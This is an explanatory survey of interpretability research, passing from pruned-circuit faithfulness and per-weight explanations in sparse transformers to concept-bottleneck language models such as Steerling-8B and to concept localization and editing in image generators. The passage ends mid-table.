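### Do pruned circuits match the model?

All the circuit sizes depend on the pruning method, and a small circuit that does the task may not be the one the model uses. A researcher replicating the work in 2026 tested this on sparse models trained on short English stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two pronoun tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on a task about question marks.

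In one test, the researcher pruned a model for a nonsense task. After a clause such as "when Leo went home", the circuit had to predict "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. That difference is reassuring, but there was no reason for the model to contain any circuit for the nonsense task.

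Pruning can produce such circuits because removing nodes can itself change the output. Suppose one node adds 5 to the logit of "is" and another subtracts 5. Their effects cancel, but if pruning removes only the second, the output shifts strongly towards "is". With thousands of nodes to choose from, an optimiser can look for combinations of removals that give almost any answer.

The researcher also compared activations before and after pruning. One node in a pronoun circuit indicated the gender of the first name in the sentence and lowered the logit of "him" if that name was female. In the complete model, the same node's value at the end of the sentence didn't depend on the first name, so it couldn't have served that function. In another case, an attention head attended to the name in the complete model but spread its attention evenly over all the tokens in the pruned circuit. The circuit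 still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. An explanation based on that circuit would not describe how the complete model finds the name.

The most direct test of faithfulness used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. If both names are female, the first rule still gives "her", but the second gives "him".

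The complete model was right on 89% of sentences with names of opposite genders and 81% of those with names of the same gender, so it must have relied mostly on the first rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched, which means they followed the second rule even though the complete model mostly followed the first.

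Normalisation is part of the problem here too, as it was with SoLU. Pruning removes most of what the layers add to the residual stream, so the final vector is smaller, and the last normalisation step then enlarges whatever remains. A few nodes that supply weak evidence in the complete model can therefore determine the answer in the pruned one. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its value in the complete model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the scaling improved the circuits' answers for names of the same gender in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one.

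These results apply less directly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because the replication switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also checked three circuits by hand and tested predictions about brackets on the complete model. They checked their circuits for the other tasks less thoroughly, so the replication's results cast more doubt on those.

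Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the stricter standard of *causal scrubbing*, under which researchers should be able to replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it takes in ordinary use, not only its average. They should also be able to swap values that their explanation treats as equivalent. In early experiments, even the first requirement was much harder to satisfy than the test with averages.

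The replication's author says that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. The distinction is fair, but the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller relies on that algorithm. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a method that finds faithful circuits. They could test each circuit with many different random subsets of the other nodes switched off, which makes it harder for a circuit to depend on a particular set of removals.

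### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without pruning the model. They set a single nonzero MLP weight to zero and find the places in a large sample of text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads the text around those places and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. For one weight, the best function checked whether the current token was "import" or "from".

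To test a function $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ says it matters. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight and $L_f$ is the loss in this test, then

$$\mathrm{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

They also run the reverse test, restoring the weight only on tokens where $f$ predicts it does *not* matter. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it on the predicted tokens leaves an increase of 1 unit, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it on all other tokens leaves an increase of 9.5 units, the recovery in the reverse test is only 0.05. A function passes if the recovery is at least 0.75 on the predicted tokens and no more than 0.25 on the others. It must also apply to no more than half the tokens, since a function that predicted the weight matters on every token would recover the entire increase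 in loss.

The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The first column uses the text from which the language model wrote the functions, and the second uses new text. The third uses ten more samples and requires the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
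| Sparse, from the replication | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The middle two rows give the fairest comparison because those models have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's pass rate is about 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text and more than six times the dense model's on the strictest test. This suggests that many of the apparent explanations in the dense model depended on the original text. Changing the language model that wrote the functions altered the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

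A weight in a sparse model usually has more influence than one in a dense model, and more influential weights were easier to explain. But when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights of similar influence, those in sparse models were still easier to explain. About a quarter of the most influential weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test.

The number of unexplained weights matters as well as the percentage, and it is far lower in the sparse model. About 98% of the weights in the replication's sparse model are zero, so about 20 of every 1,000 entries in its weight matrices are nonzero. At the rate in the table, the method explains about 2 of those 20 and leaves 18 unexplained. In the dense model, all 1,000 entries are nonzero, and the method explains about 15 and leaves 985 unexplained.

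A weight can fail the test and still have a clear role, because the functions use only nearby tokens and can't easily express a condition such as being inside an open string. Passing the test shows when a weight matters, but not what it computes. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, but its nine incoming weights matter under different conditions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, which a single label for the neuron would hide.

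These tests provide some of the evidence needed to control a model. If a weight matters only after "import" or "from", changing it should have little effect on most other predictions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured where removing a weight affects the loss, but they didn't try to produce a chosen change in the output. To edit the model, someone would also need to know which way to change the weight and whether other weights would compensate.

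## Language models whose predictions pass through named concepts

After training a sparse model, researchers still have to work out what each part means. They can instead write a list of concepts first and train a model to make its predictions from them.

### How information leaks around a bottleneck

A *concept bottleneck* model has two stages. The first scores the input on the named concepts, and the second makes a prediction from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classification. For example, a model that rates restaurant reviews might give a review 0.9 for "good food" and 0.8 for "slow service", then turn those scores into a rating of three stars. Someone who thinks the service score is wrong can set it to 0 and get a new rating.

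If the list leaves out something relevant, such as the price, the second stage can't use it. This is a bigger problem in a language model, which has to choose among many thousands of tokens. For example, knowing that a sentence is about South American geography isn't enough to complete "The capital of Peru is".

The scores can also carry information that their names don't describe. The model might score good food at 0.9 in expensive restaurants and at 0.8 in cheap ones. A reader would see praise for the food in both cases, but the second stage could use the difference as a signal of price. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. Editing the score still changes the prediction, but the name no longer describes everything the score contributes.

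Designers often make up for missing concepts by adding a side channel, a second set of numbers with no assigned meaning. However, the model can also store a named concept in the side channel and make predictions without using that concept's score. CB-LLM, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this hybrid design to language models. According to a survey by Gao and colleagues, CB-LLM uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from the side channel. Adversarial training of this kind generally trains a classifier to predict the concept from the side channel while training the model to make the classifier fail. If no classifier can do better than chance, the model has to get the concept from its named score.

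In practice, training uses one classifier, and the information may remain in a form that classifier can't detect. A fairer check would be to train a new, stronger classifier on the side channel after the model is finished.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs, a company that specialises in interpretable models, published *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* in June 2026. The paper applies the idea on a much larger scale. It presents Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts.

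Guide Labs needed training text with concept labels, but no suitable list of concepts existed. It used a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, to tag 44 million short passages without a preset list, which produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm sorted these into 80,000 groups. The company discarded about 17,000 groups that the language model rated as incoherent, used the model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts. Nearly all are subjects, such as blockchain-based digital assets, and about 80 describe tone.

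A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled 11 billion passages, totalling 1.24 trillion tokens. Each label applies to a whole passage, typically about 150 tokens long, so it doesn't show which tokens express the concept.

People found the automatic names reasonable. For each of 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the concept's most characteristic words, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts. The labels on individual passages are less convincing. A language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means that the concept is at least minimally present. The training loss also treats every concept missing from a passage's labels as absent, so it penalises the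 model for detecting a concept that the labeller overlooked.

### A sum of three parts

Steerling is a diffusion language model that writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts as mask tokens, which the model replaces over several steps. Its 32 layers form a fairly ordinary transformer, and the concept module comes after the last layer.

At each position, one small network reads the transformer's final vector $h$ and gives every named concept a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1. Another gives strengths $u_j$ to 101,196 *discovered* concepts, which have no names and which the model learns for itself. Every concept has a learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The module adds these up in proportion to their strengths and passes on

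$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \hat k=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_j u_jU_j.$$

The remainder, $\varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$, is whatever the concepts fail to capture. (The company calls it the residual, but it isn't the residual stream.) The output stage is linear, so the logit of a token $y$ splits into the same three parts:

$$\ell_y=\hat k^\top W_y+\hat u^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y,$$

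where $W_y$ is the output vector for that token.

Training combines four losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting masked tokens, computed from $\bar h$. The second compares the named strengths with the labels. Since a label covers a whole passage, the model first combines a concept's strengths across the tokens as $1-\prod_t(1-k_t)$, which is high if the concept is strong at even one token. For example, if two tokens have strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 and the rest have 0, the passage scores $1-0.5\times0.4=0.8$. The third loss trains the discovered concepts to supply what the correctly labelled concepts leave out of $h$. The fourth penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts.

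The last loss has the same purpose as the adversary in CB-LLM, but it detects only linear overlap. Suppose a named strength takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and a discovered strength is 1 when the named one is 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Their correlation is zero, yet the discovered strength can be used to tell exactly when the named one is 0.5.

Guide Labs also tried to keep the names meaningful by often passing the correct labels, instead of the model's own scores, to the output stage during pretraining. In a trial with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, phasing out all of these labels did not change prediction quality, so the usual performance tests would have missed the effect on the names. A language model rated how well each concept's favoured tokens matched its name, and the ratings levelled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when half the labels were kept.

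Overlap between the named and discovered parts also rose sharply in the last third of Steerling's pretraining. A shorter second stage of training, with an extra penalty for overlap between the named part and the remainder, reduced it by 19%.

### Is it still a bottleneck?

Substituting the definition of $\varepsilon$ into the sum gives $\bar h=h$. When nobody edits the concepts, the output stage therefore receives exactly what it would have received without the module, so nothing forces information to pass through the named concepts. Training only encourages this, partly by randomly dropping the remainder, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% afterwards.

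An ordinary sparse autoencoder can give an equally exact sum if its reconstruction error counts as the last term, because that error is by definition whatever the other terms leave out. Steerling's training adds directions whose meanings are chosen in advance and that together account for most of the final vector. Steerling meets the causal criterion only if the remainder stays fixed during an edit. If the module recalculated the remainder after someone deleted a concept, the new remainder would include the deleted part and the output wouldn't change.

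In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version of Guide Labs' module that had no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through named or discovered concepts. They reported almost the same benchmark accuracy with and without the module. But in the company's 2026 trials, removing the remainder lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, from about 36% to 31%, and the company kept the remainder.

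These results are hard to reconcile. They may differ because the newer version saves memory by building all its discovered vectors from 256 shared ones. Without a remainder, the discovered part can therefore represent only a small portion of the space that $h$ occupies.

### What deleting a concept does

Suppose that Steerling is about to write "oven", and that the token's logit is

$$2.0+0.5+0.3=2.8,$$

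with 2.0 from a named concept, "baking", 0.5 from discovered concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. Setting the strength of "baking" to zero and holding the other parts fixed lowers the logit to exactly 0.8. Compared with a token that "baking" doesn't affect, the odds of "oven" fall by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

If the concept "baking" adds 2.0 to the logit of "oven" and 1.8 to the logit of "stove", deleting it reduces the lead of "oven" over "stove" by only 0.2. A concept's large contribution can therefore explain why the model favours words about baking without explaining why it chose "oven" over "stove".

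The sum also doesn't show how deleting the concept affects later tokens. The deletion happens after the last layer, so attention at later positions can still use what the layers computed about baking. If the model writes "kitchen" instead, processing that word with the earlier text may activate "baking" again. Even if someone deletes the concept at every position, the discovered concepts might still bring the subject back. Finding out how the deletion affects a whole answer requires generating that answer.

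Subtracting a concept can have odd effects even on a single token, because its vector raises some logits and lowers others, and removing it raises the ones it lowered. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Guide Labs now subtracts a concept only for tokens whose logits it raises. This prevents those unwanted increases, but it is no longer the same as deleting the concept from the sum.

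### How much the named concepts carry

Guide Labs measures the concept module's share of a prediction by adding the absolute sizes of the named and discovered contributions, then dividing by the total that also includes the remainder. This share averages 87.6% in the finished model.

This measure doesn't separate the named concepts from the discovered ones, so it can't show how much of a prediction a person can understand. Because it uses absolute sizes, it can also overstate the module's contribution. If the named part adds 5, the discovered part subtracts 3 and the remainder adds 1, the module's share is 8/9, or 89%. But the logit is 3, and a third of that comes from the remainder.

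In smaller models, the share tended to rise with training compute, as did the match between concepts and their names. The company concludes that models become easier to understand as they grow. For Steerling, however, the trend predicted 91.9%, which is higher than the measured share. The trend also covers only the concept module, not the transformer underneath it.

### What the module costs

Adding the module makes predictions somewhat worse for a given amount of training compute. Ismail and colleagues called this a fixed tax, because the gap between the loss curves with and without the module was small and almost constant. Guide Labs repeated the comparison with more models in 2026 and again concluded that the gap does not grow with scale.

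In the newer curves, the fitted loss falls by about 18% for ordinary next-token models and 21% for models with concepts over a thirtyfold increase in compute, so the gap between them narrows. The company attributes at least part of this narrowing to its smallest models, in which the concept module takes up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest models in that comparison. Its loss was 2.72, and the better of two extrapolations had predicted 2.61. The prediction was fairly good for such a large extrapolation, but it doesn't show how much the module raises the loss at that size. To measure that, the company would need to train the same model on the same data without the module.

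It instead compares Steerling with published models of similar size, which by its account used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the last column averages the other six tests.

| Model | All seven tests | GSM8K | Other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
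| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B comes entirely from GSM8K, since both older models do better on the other six tests. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during the second stage of training, which included about 16 billion tokens of mathematics. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but the models differ too much in data and compute to tell how much the module lowers performance. The other models in the comparison date from 2023 to early 2025, so matching them would not make Steerling competitive with the best models of 2026.

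All these figures come from the company that built the model. No outside group seems to have published a test of Steerling's explanations or steering as of October 2026.

### Steering through a named concept

Guide Labs steers Steerling towards a concept by adding the concept's vector to the residual stream in the later layers, at every position that is still masked, rather than relying on edits to the final sum. The company argues that this is better than ordinary steering because the vector is a direction the model already relies on, so nobody has to estimate one from activations.

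The first tests gave little support to that argument. After pretraining, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. The output stage uses these vectors after the last layer, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction. The company says these additions sometimes failed because the model had never encountered any in training.

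It therefore trained the model to respond to concept vectors. In four short training phases, it added these vectors and rewarded the model for activating the matching concept and favouring words characteristic of that concept. This required a separate dataset of about 400 million tokens with labels on individual tokens.

A language model then rated how clearly the generated text expressed each of 72 randomly chosen concepts and how well it read, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The concept score rose from 1.07 after pretraining to 1.25 in the finished model, and the quality score rose from 0.97 to 1.06. The finished model's combined score was 1.15, about the same as from prompting the pretrained model.

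The steering phases may account for only a small part of the higher concept score. In a shorter experiment, adding them to continued training raised the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24. They raised quality more, from 0.99 to 1.14, and had little effect on benchmark accuracy.

The judge was Mistral-Small-3.1, which had also written the tags and named the concepts, so human ratings would be a useful check. It is unclear whether building the concepts in gives people more control than finding them afterwards, because the built-in vectors were not compared with ordinary steering vectors computed from average activations.

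### Flags inside the layers

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) put named concepts inside the transformer's layers. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 residual stream entries in Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag should be high when the model's answer depends on its concept and near zero otherwise.

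They fine-tuned the model in two stages. First they wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer, so that the model could learn to use them. Then they stopped supplying the values and penalised the model for setting its own flags wrongly.

Overwriting the flags afterwards changed what the model wrote. Given the prompt "Tell me a funny story", the model wrote about a dog when the flags for animals and dogs were switched on. It wrote about an owl and a squirrel when the animals flag was left on and the dogs flag was forced off.

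The model could have encoded each concept separately in the other 3,056 entries and not used the flags. Ye and Cui checked by training probes on those entries at layer 10. The probes detected the five concepts with an average accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 82.3% for probes on the whole vector in the original model. For finance, a concept without a flag, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. Some of the information had apparently moved into the flags.

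The paper attributes this to efficiency, since a second copy of a concept takes up space that the model could use for something else. The first stage of training supplied correct flags at every layer specifically to make the model depend on them, so the paper understates that stage's role when it says that nothing in the training required the model to use the flags. The probes also show that much of the information remained outside the flags. The evidence for steering is mostly example stories, which don't show how often it works.

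Still, the experiment shows an advantage of putting concepts earlier in the model. Later layers can use a flag to produce a different story, whereas in Steerling only the output stage uses the named strengths. But a flag's effect passes through many nonlinear layers, so its contribution to a token can't be calculated as a simple sum.

Flags also use up space in the residual stream. With 16 reserved entries, perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose from 11.04 to 11.16, and with 128 it rose to 12.22. Each concept needs at least one entry, so a list as long as Steerling's wouldn't fit.

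### How did the model compute the concept?

A concept's exact contribution to a logit shows how much the concept changed that logit, but not why the concept was active. Concept strengths depend on the computation in all 32 of Steerling's layers, which contain most of its parameters and are no easier to interpret than those of another transformer. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit and says its guarantee covers particular questions, not every neuron or attention head.

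In one of the company's examples, Steerling is asked whether to put all one's savings into one stock, and it recommends spreading the risk. The concepts that contributed most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading". These concepts describe the answer's subject matter, and advice to buy the stock would probably have drawn on them too, so they don't explain why the model advised against it.

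Ismail and colleagues use *integrated gradients* to find which words in a prompt activated a concept. This method moves each word's vector in small steps from the mask token's vector to its real value, and averages how sensitive the concept's strength is to those changes along the way. The method gives each word an importance score, but doesn't identify the attention heads or neurons that connected the word to the concept.

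Guide Labs argues that the method suits Steerling because the model learned in training what a mask means. It also argues that the steps stay within states the model was trained on, but this is true only of the two endpoints, because each token in training was either masked or intact, never a blend.

Steerling can also list training passages that resemble its output. The company says this shows similarity, not influence, so a listed passage may have had no effect on the answer.

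Guide Labs based little of the design on mechanisms that researchers had found in trained models. It started from the failings of post-hoc methods, such as probes that detect information a model doesn't use, and sparse autoencoders that find different features when trained from different random initial values. It borrowed the general idea that models represent concepts as directions, and designed the architecture to enforce it.

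Its claim that giving each concept its own vector avoids superposition is too strong. Steerling's final vector has 4,096 entries, so 33,732 concept vectors can't all be perpendicular to one another, and some must overlap even if training gives each one a name.

The strengths of the named concepts could still make mechanistic work easier. In activation patching, researchers could measure the strength of "Risk and Danger" instead of a difference between logits. By patching one attention head at a time, they could find which heads raise that strength when the prompt mentions putting all one's savings into one stock.

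## Image generators: locating concepts and building them in

Some questions about control are easier to test on images, because a program can check whether a tree has disappeared from a picture and whether anything else has changed. Researchers switched concepts on and off inside image generators years before Guide Labs trained Steerling. Steerling's division into named and unnamed concepts extends a design first tried on images.

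### Switching objects off and on

Before diffusion models, the leading image generators were *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Many of the generator's layers are convolutional, and each *unit* in these layers produces a small grid of activations, with one activation for each region of the image.

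In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for units that match objects. They enlarged a unit's activation grid to the size of the image, marked where it exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked areas with those a separate program labelled as, say, tables. The score is the area marked by both the unit and the program, divided by the area marked by either. If the unit marks 100 pixels, the program marks 120, and 55 pixels overlap, the score is 55/165, or 0.33. One unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, which varied in colour, material and shape.

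A match of this kind is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues also changed the units directly, setting them to zero to remove an object or to a typical high value to add one. Most objects depend on several units, so they used an optimiser to search for the set with the largest effect on the object's pixels. In generated conference rooms, turning off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people. Other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs had been. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it.

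Adding objects had limits too. Activating 20 door units at one point on a building produced a door of a suitable size and style, but activating them in the sky or on a tree produced nothing. Later layers can apparently cancel a door that doesn't fit its surroundings.

The most practical result was a way to reduce visible defects in generated images. A person could find 20 units that were most active on defective images in about ten minutes. Turning these units off improved the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. On images that had strongly activated the units, FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas turning off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time.

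This repaired a generator that had already been trained. Bau and colleagues also compared generators trained in different ways. Giving the discriminator, the second network used in training, statistics about a whole batch of images increased the variety of objects, parts and materials that the generator's units matched by more than 40%. But its designers introduced this method to improve the images, and the units were counted later.

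### How a prompt reaches the picture

Many text-to-image diffusion models remove noise with a *U-Net*, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. A separate *text encoder* turns the prompt into vectors, and *cross-attention* layers bring them into the U-Net. Each position in the image supplies a query, while the words of the prompt supply the keys and values:

$$M=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=MV,$$

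where $d$ is the length of each query and key. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight that image position $i$ gives to word $j$. Plotting one word's weights over the whole image shows where that word has its effect.

Changing a single word in a prompt often changes the entire picture, even when the starting noise is the same. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) keep the layout by generating the original and edited images in parallel. At each step, the edited image uses the original's attention weights $M$ but its own values $V$. For example, if a position in the image gives 80% of its attention to "bicycle" and the user replaces that word with "car", the position gives 80% to "car" and copies information about a car instead.

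When a user adds a phrase, the method keeps the old weights only for the words both prompts share. A user can also strengthen or weaken one word's effect by multiplying its weights by a number between −2 and 2, for example to make a ball more or less fluffy.

When an edit replaces a bicycle with a car, the attention weights copied from the original image can interfere with the new content, because the two objects have different shapes. When Hertz and colleagues kept those weights for every step, the requested car could come out as a bicycle. The layout forms in the early steps, so they can stop copying the weights after that and let the car take its own shape. The user has to choose how much of the original picture to keep.

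The evidence is mostly example images, but the method follows directly from what cross-attention does. It changes one image at a time, without retraining or otherwise altering the model.

### A single layer for an artist's style

An artist who wants a company to remove their style from a generator needs a permanent change. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for where to make such a change in Stable Diffusion. They used causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues had for language models, adding noise to a name such as "Van Gogh" and then restoring each layer. They measured the effect of each restoration with CLIP-Score, the similarity between an image and a caption as computed by CLIP, a model trained on captioned images.

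In the U-Net, many layers could restore the image, and these layers varied with the attribute. The first self-attention layer, where image positions exchange information, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers mostly had little effect. In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first of the 12 self-attention layers could restore the image, and only at the last token of the subject.

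Basu and colleagues' editing method, Diff-QuickFix, changes the output matrix $W$ of that layer. For each pair of captions, $k_i$ is the matrix's input for the concept to remove, and $v_i$ is its original output for the replacement, such as a plain "painting". The method minimises

$$\sum_i\|Wk_i-v_i\|^2+\lambda\|W-W_0\|^2,$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. The solution is

$$W=\Big(\lambda W_0+\sum_i v_ik_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

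For example, suppose single numbers replace the matrices, with $W_0=1$, $k=1$ and a desired output of 3. If $\lambda=1$, then $W=(1+3)/(1+1)=2$, halfway between the old output and the desired one. If $\lambda=0.1$, then $W\approx2.8$, which brings the output closer to 3 but moves the weight further from its original value.

The calculation takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues report that it is 1,000 times faster than methods that fine-tune the U-Net, with similar CLIP-Scores. In one test, they edited a model to depict the president of the United States as Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump. The images' similarity to Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. They also removed the styles of 50 artists from one model.

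The same edit at the other 11 self-attention layers didn't produce the intended changes. Here the trace did show where to edit, unlike in Hase and colleagues' experiments with GPT-J, where edits worked at almost every layer. Edits at later layers may fail because the first layer gathers the words of a name at the name's last token, and changing what a later layer adds would leave that information in the residual stream.

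### Different models, different layers

The result did not carry over to all newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the same single location in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind, T5. When they traced the U-Nets, only about 5% of the layers in SD-XL had an effect, and none in DeepFloyd had a strong one.

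LocoGen therefore tests the cross-attention layers in another way. It gives a few neighbouring layers a prompt for an ordinary painting and all the others a prompt that mentions Van Gogh. If his style disappears, those few layers control it. SD-XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 54,740 ways to choose three of them but only 68 ways to choose three neighbours. Restricting the search to neighbours makes it practical but would miss a mechanism spread over distant layers.

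For each attribute, the table gives the first layer of the group that controls it. OpenJourney has a similar architecture to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and was fine-tuned on images from another generator.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt. Layers starting at 6 controlled who appeared as the British monarch, and layers starting at 12 controlled who appeared as the American president. Five people judged 132 pairs of images from across the models and confirmed that the attribute had changed in 92.58% of cases.

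Tracing tests whether restoring one layer is sufficient, while LocoGen tests whether a few layers are necessary. Their results can differ if a style needs several layers to work together, which may explain why these layers control style even though tracing found most cross-attention layers unimportant.

Basu and colleagues then edited the key and value matrices of the located layers with a formula like the one in Diff-QuickFix. This removed styles and objects and updated facts in all the models in the table, though it removed styles less completely from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD-XL. Editing only the located layers worked better than editing every cross-attention layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they also weakened styles by switching off 50 or 100 of 1,280 neurons in the located layers, but this reduced image quality, probably because those neurons also affect other attributes.

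The edit failed on DeepFloyd even though LocoGen had found layers that controlled the image. DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, lets each token draw on both earlier and later tokens, so tokens after the subject can also contain information about it. The edit changed only what the model did with the subject's last token. Besides targeting the right layers, it had to match how T5 spreads information over the prompt.

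### Choosing the concepts before training

Designers can avoid searching for each concept by giving it a fixed place in the model before training. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) does this in GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders (models that learn to compress and rebuild images). The method requires training images labeled for every chosen concept, such as "smiling".

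The bottleneck computes two vectors for each concept from the preceding layer's output, $w_i^+$ for when it is present and $w_i^-$ for when it is absent. A small network estimates the probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present, and the bottleneck passes on the mixture

$$w_i=\hat c_i\,w_i^+ +(1-\hat c_i)\,w_i^-.$$

An extra vector encodes everything not on the list. To add a smile, the user sets the smile's probability to 1 and regenerates the image.

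The training loss has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{concept}}+\beta L_{\text{orth}}.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for the type of generator, and $L_{\text{concept}}$ compares the probabilities with the labels. $L_{\text{orth}}$ penalises similarity in direction between each concept's vector and the extra one. This penalty has the same purpose as Steerling's overlap penalty and a similar weakness.

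For each concept, Ismail and colleagues collected 1,000 generated images in which a classifier did not detect it. They switched the concept on, generated the images again, and counted how often the classifier now detected it. The table gives the success rates for faces, alongside those for the best ordinary method of supplying the concepts as an input.

| Generator | Ordinary, 8 concepts | Bottleneck, 8 concepts | Ordinary, 40 concepts | Bottleneck, 40 concepts |
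|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 9.2% | 25.6% | 2.9% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion | 7.2% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.9% | 16.3% | 5.3% | 15.5% |

The bottleneck did better throughout and lost little accuracy with a longer list, but even the best version failed about three-quarters of the time. The diffusion model may have done worst because its bottleneck comes after the middle of the U-Net. U-Nets usually have direct connections from early layers to late ones, which would let information about a face bypass the concepts.

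Ismail and colleagues report that the bottleneck doesn't reduce image quality, and show faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

### Adding concepts to a finished generator

Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, insert a small autoencoder into a generator whose weights stay fixed. The encoder turns the generator's activations into concept scores and a short unlabelled vector, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from these. An existing classifier labels the generated images, so the method needs no labelled photographs.

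Training also includes steering. It changes one concept at random, generates the new image, and penalises the autoencoder if the classifier doesn't detect the intended change. Ismail and colleagues' losses include no comparable penalty.

A simpler version, the concept controller, has no decoder. It predicts the concepts from the generator's activations, then searches for a small change to those activations that produces the desired prediction. Training times in the table are in hours on an Nvidia V100 processor.

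| Method | Steering success | FID | Training time, GAN | Training time, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
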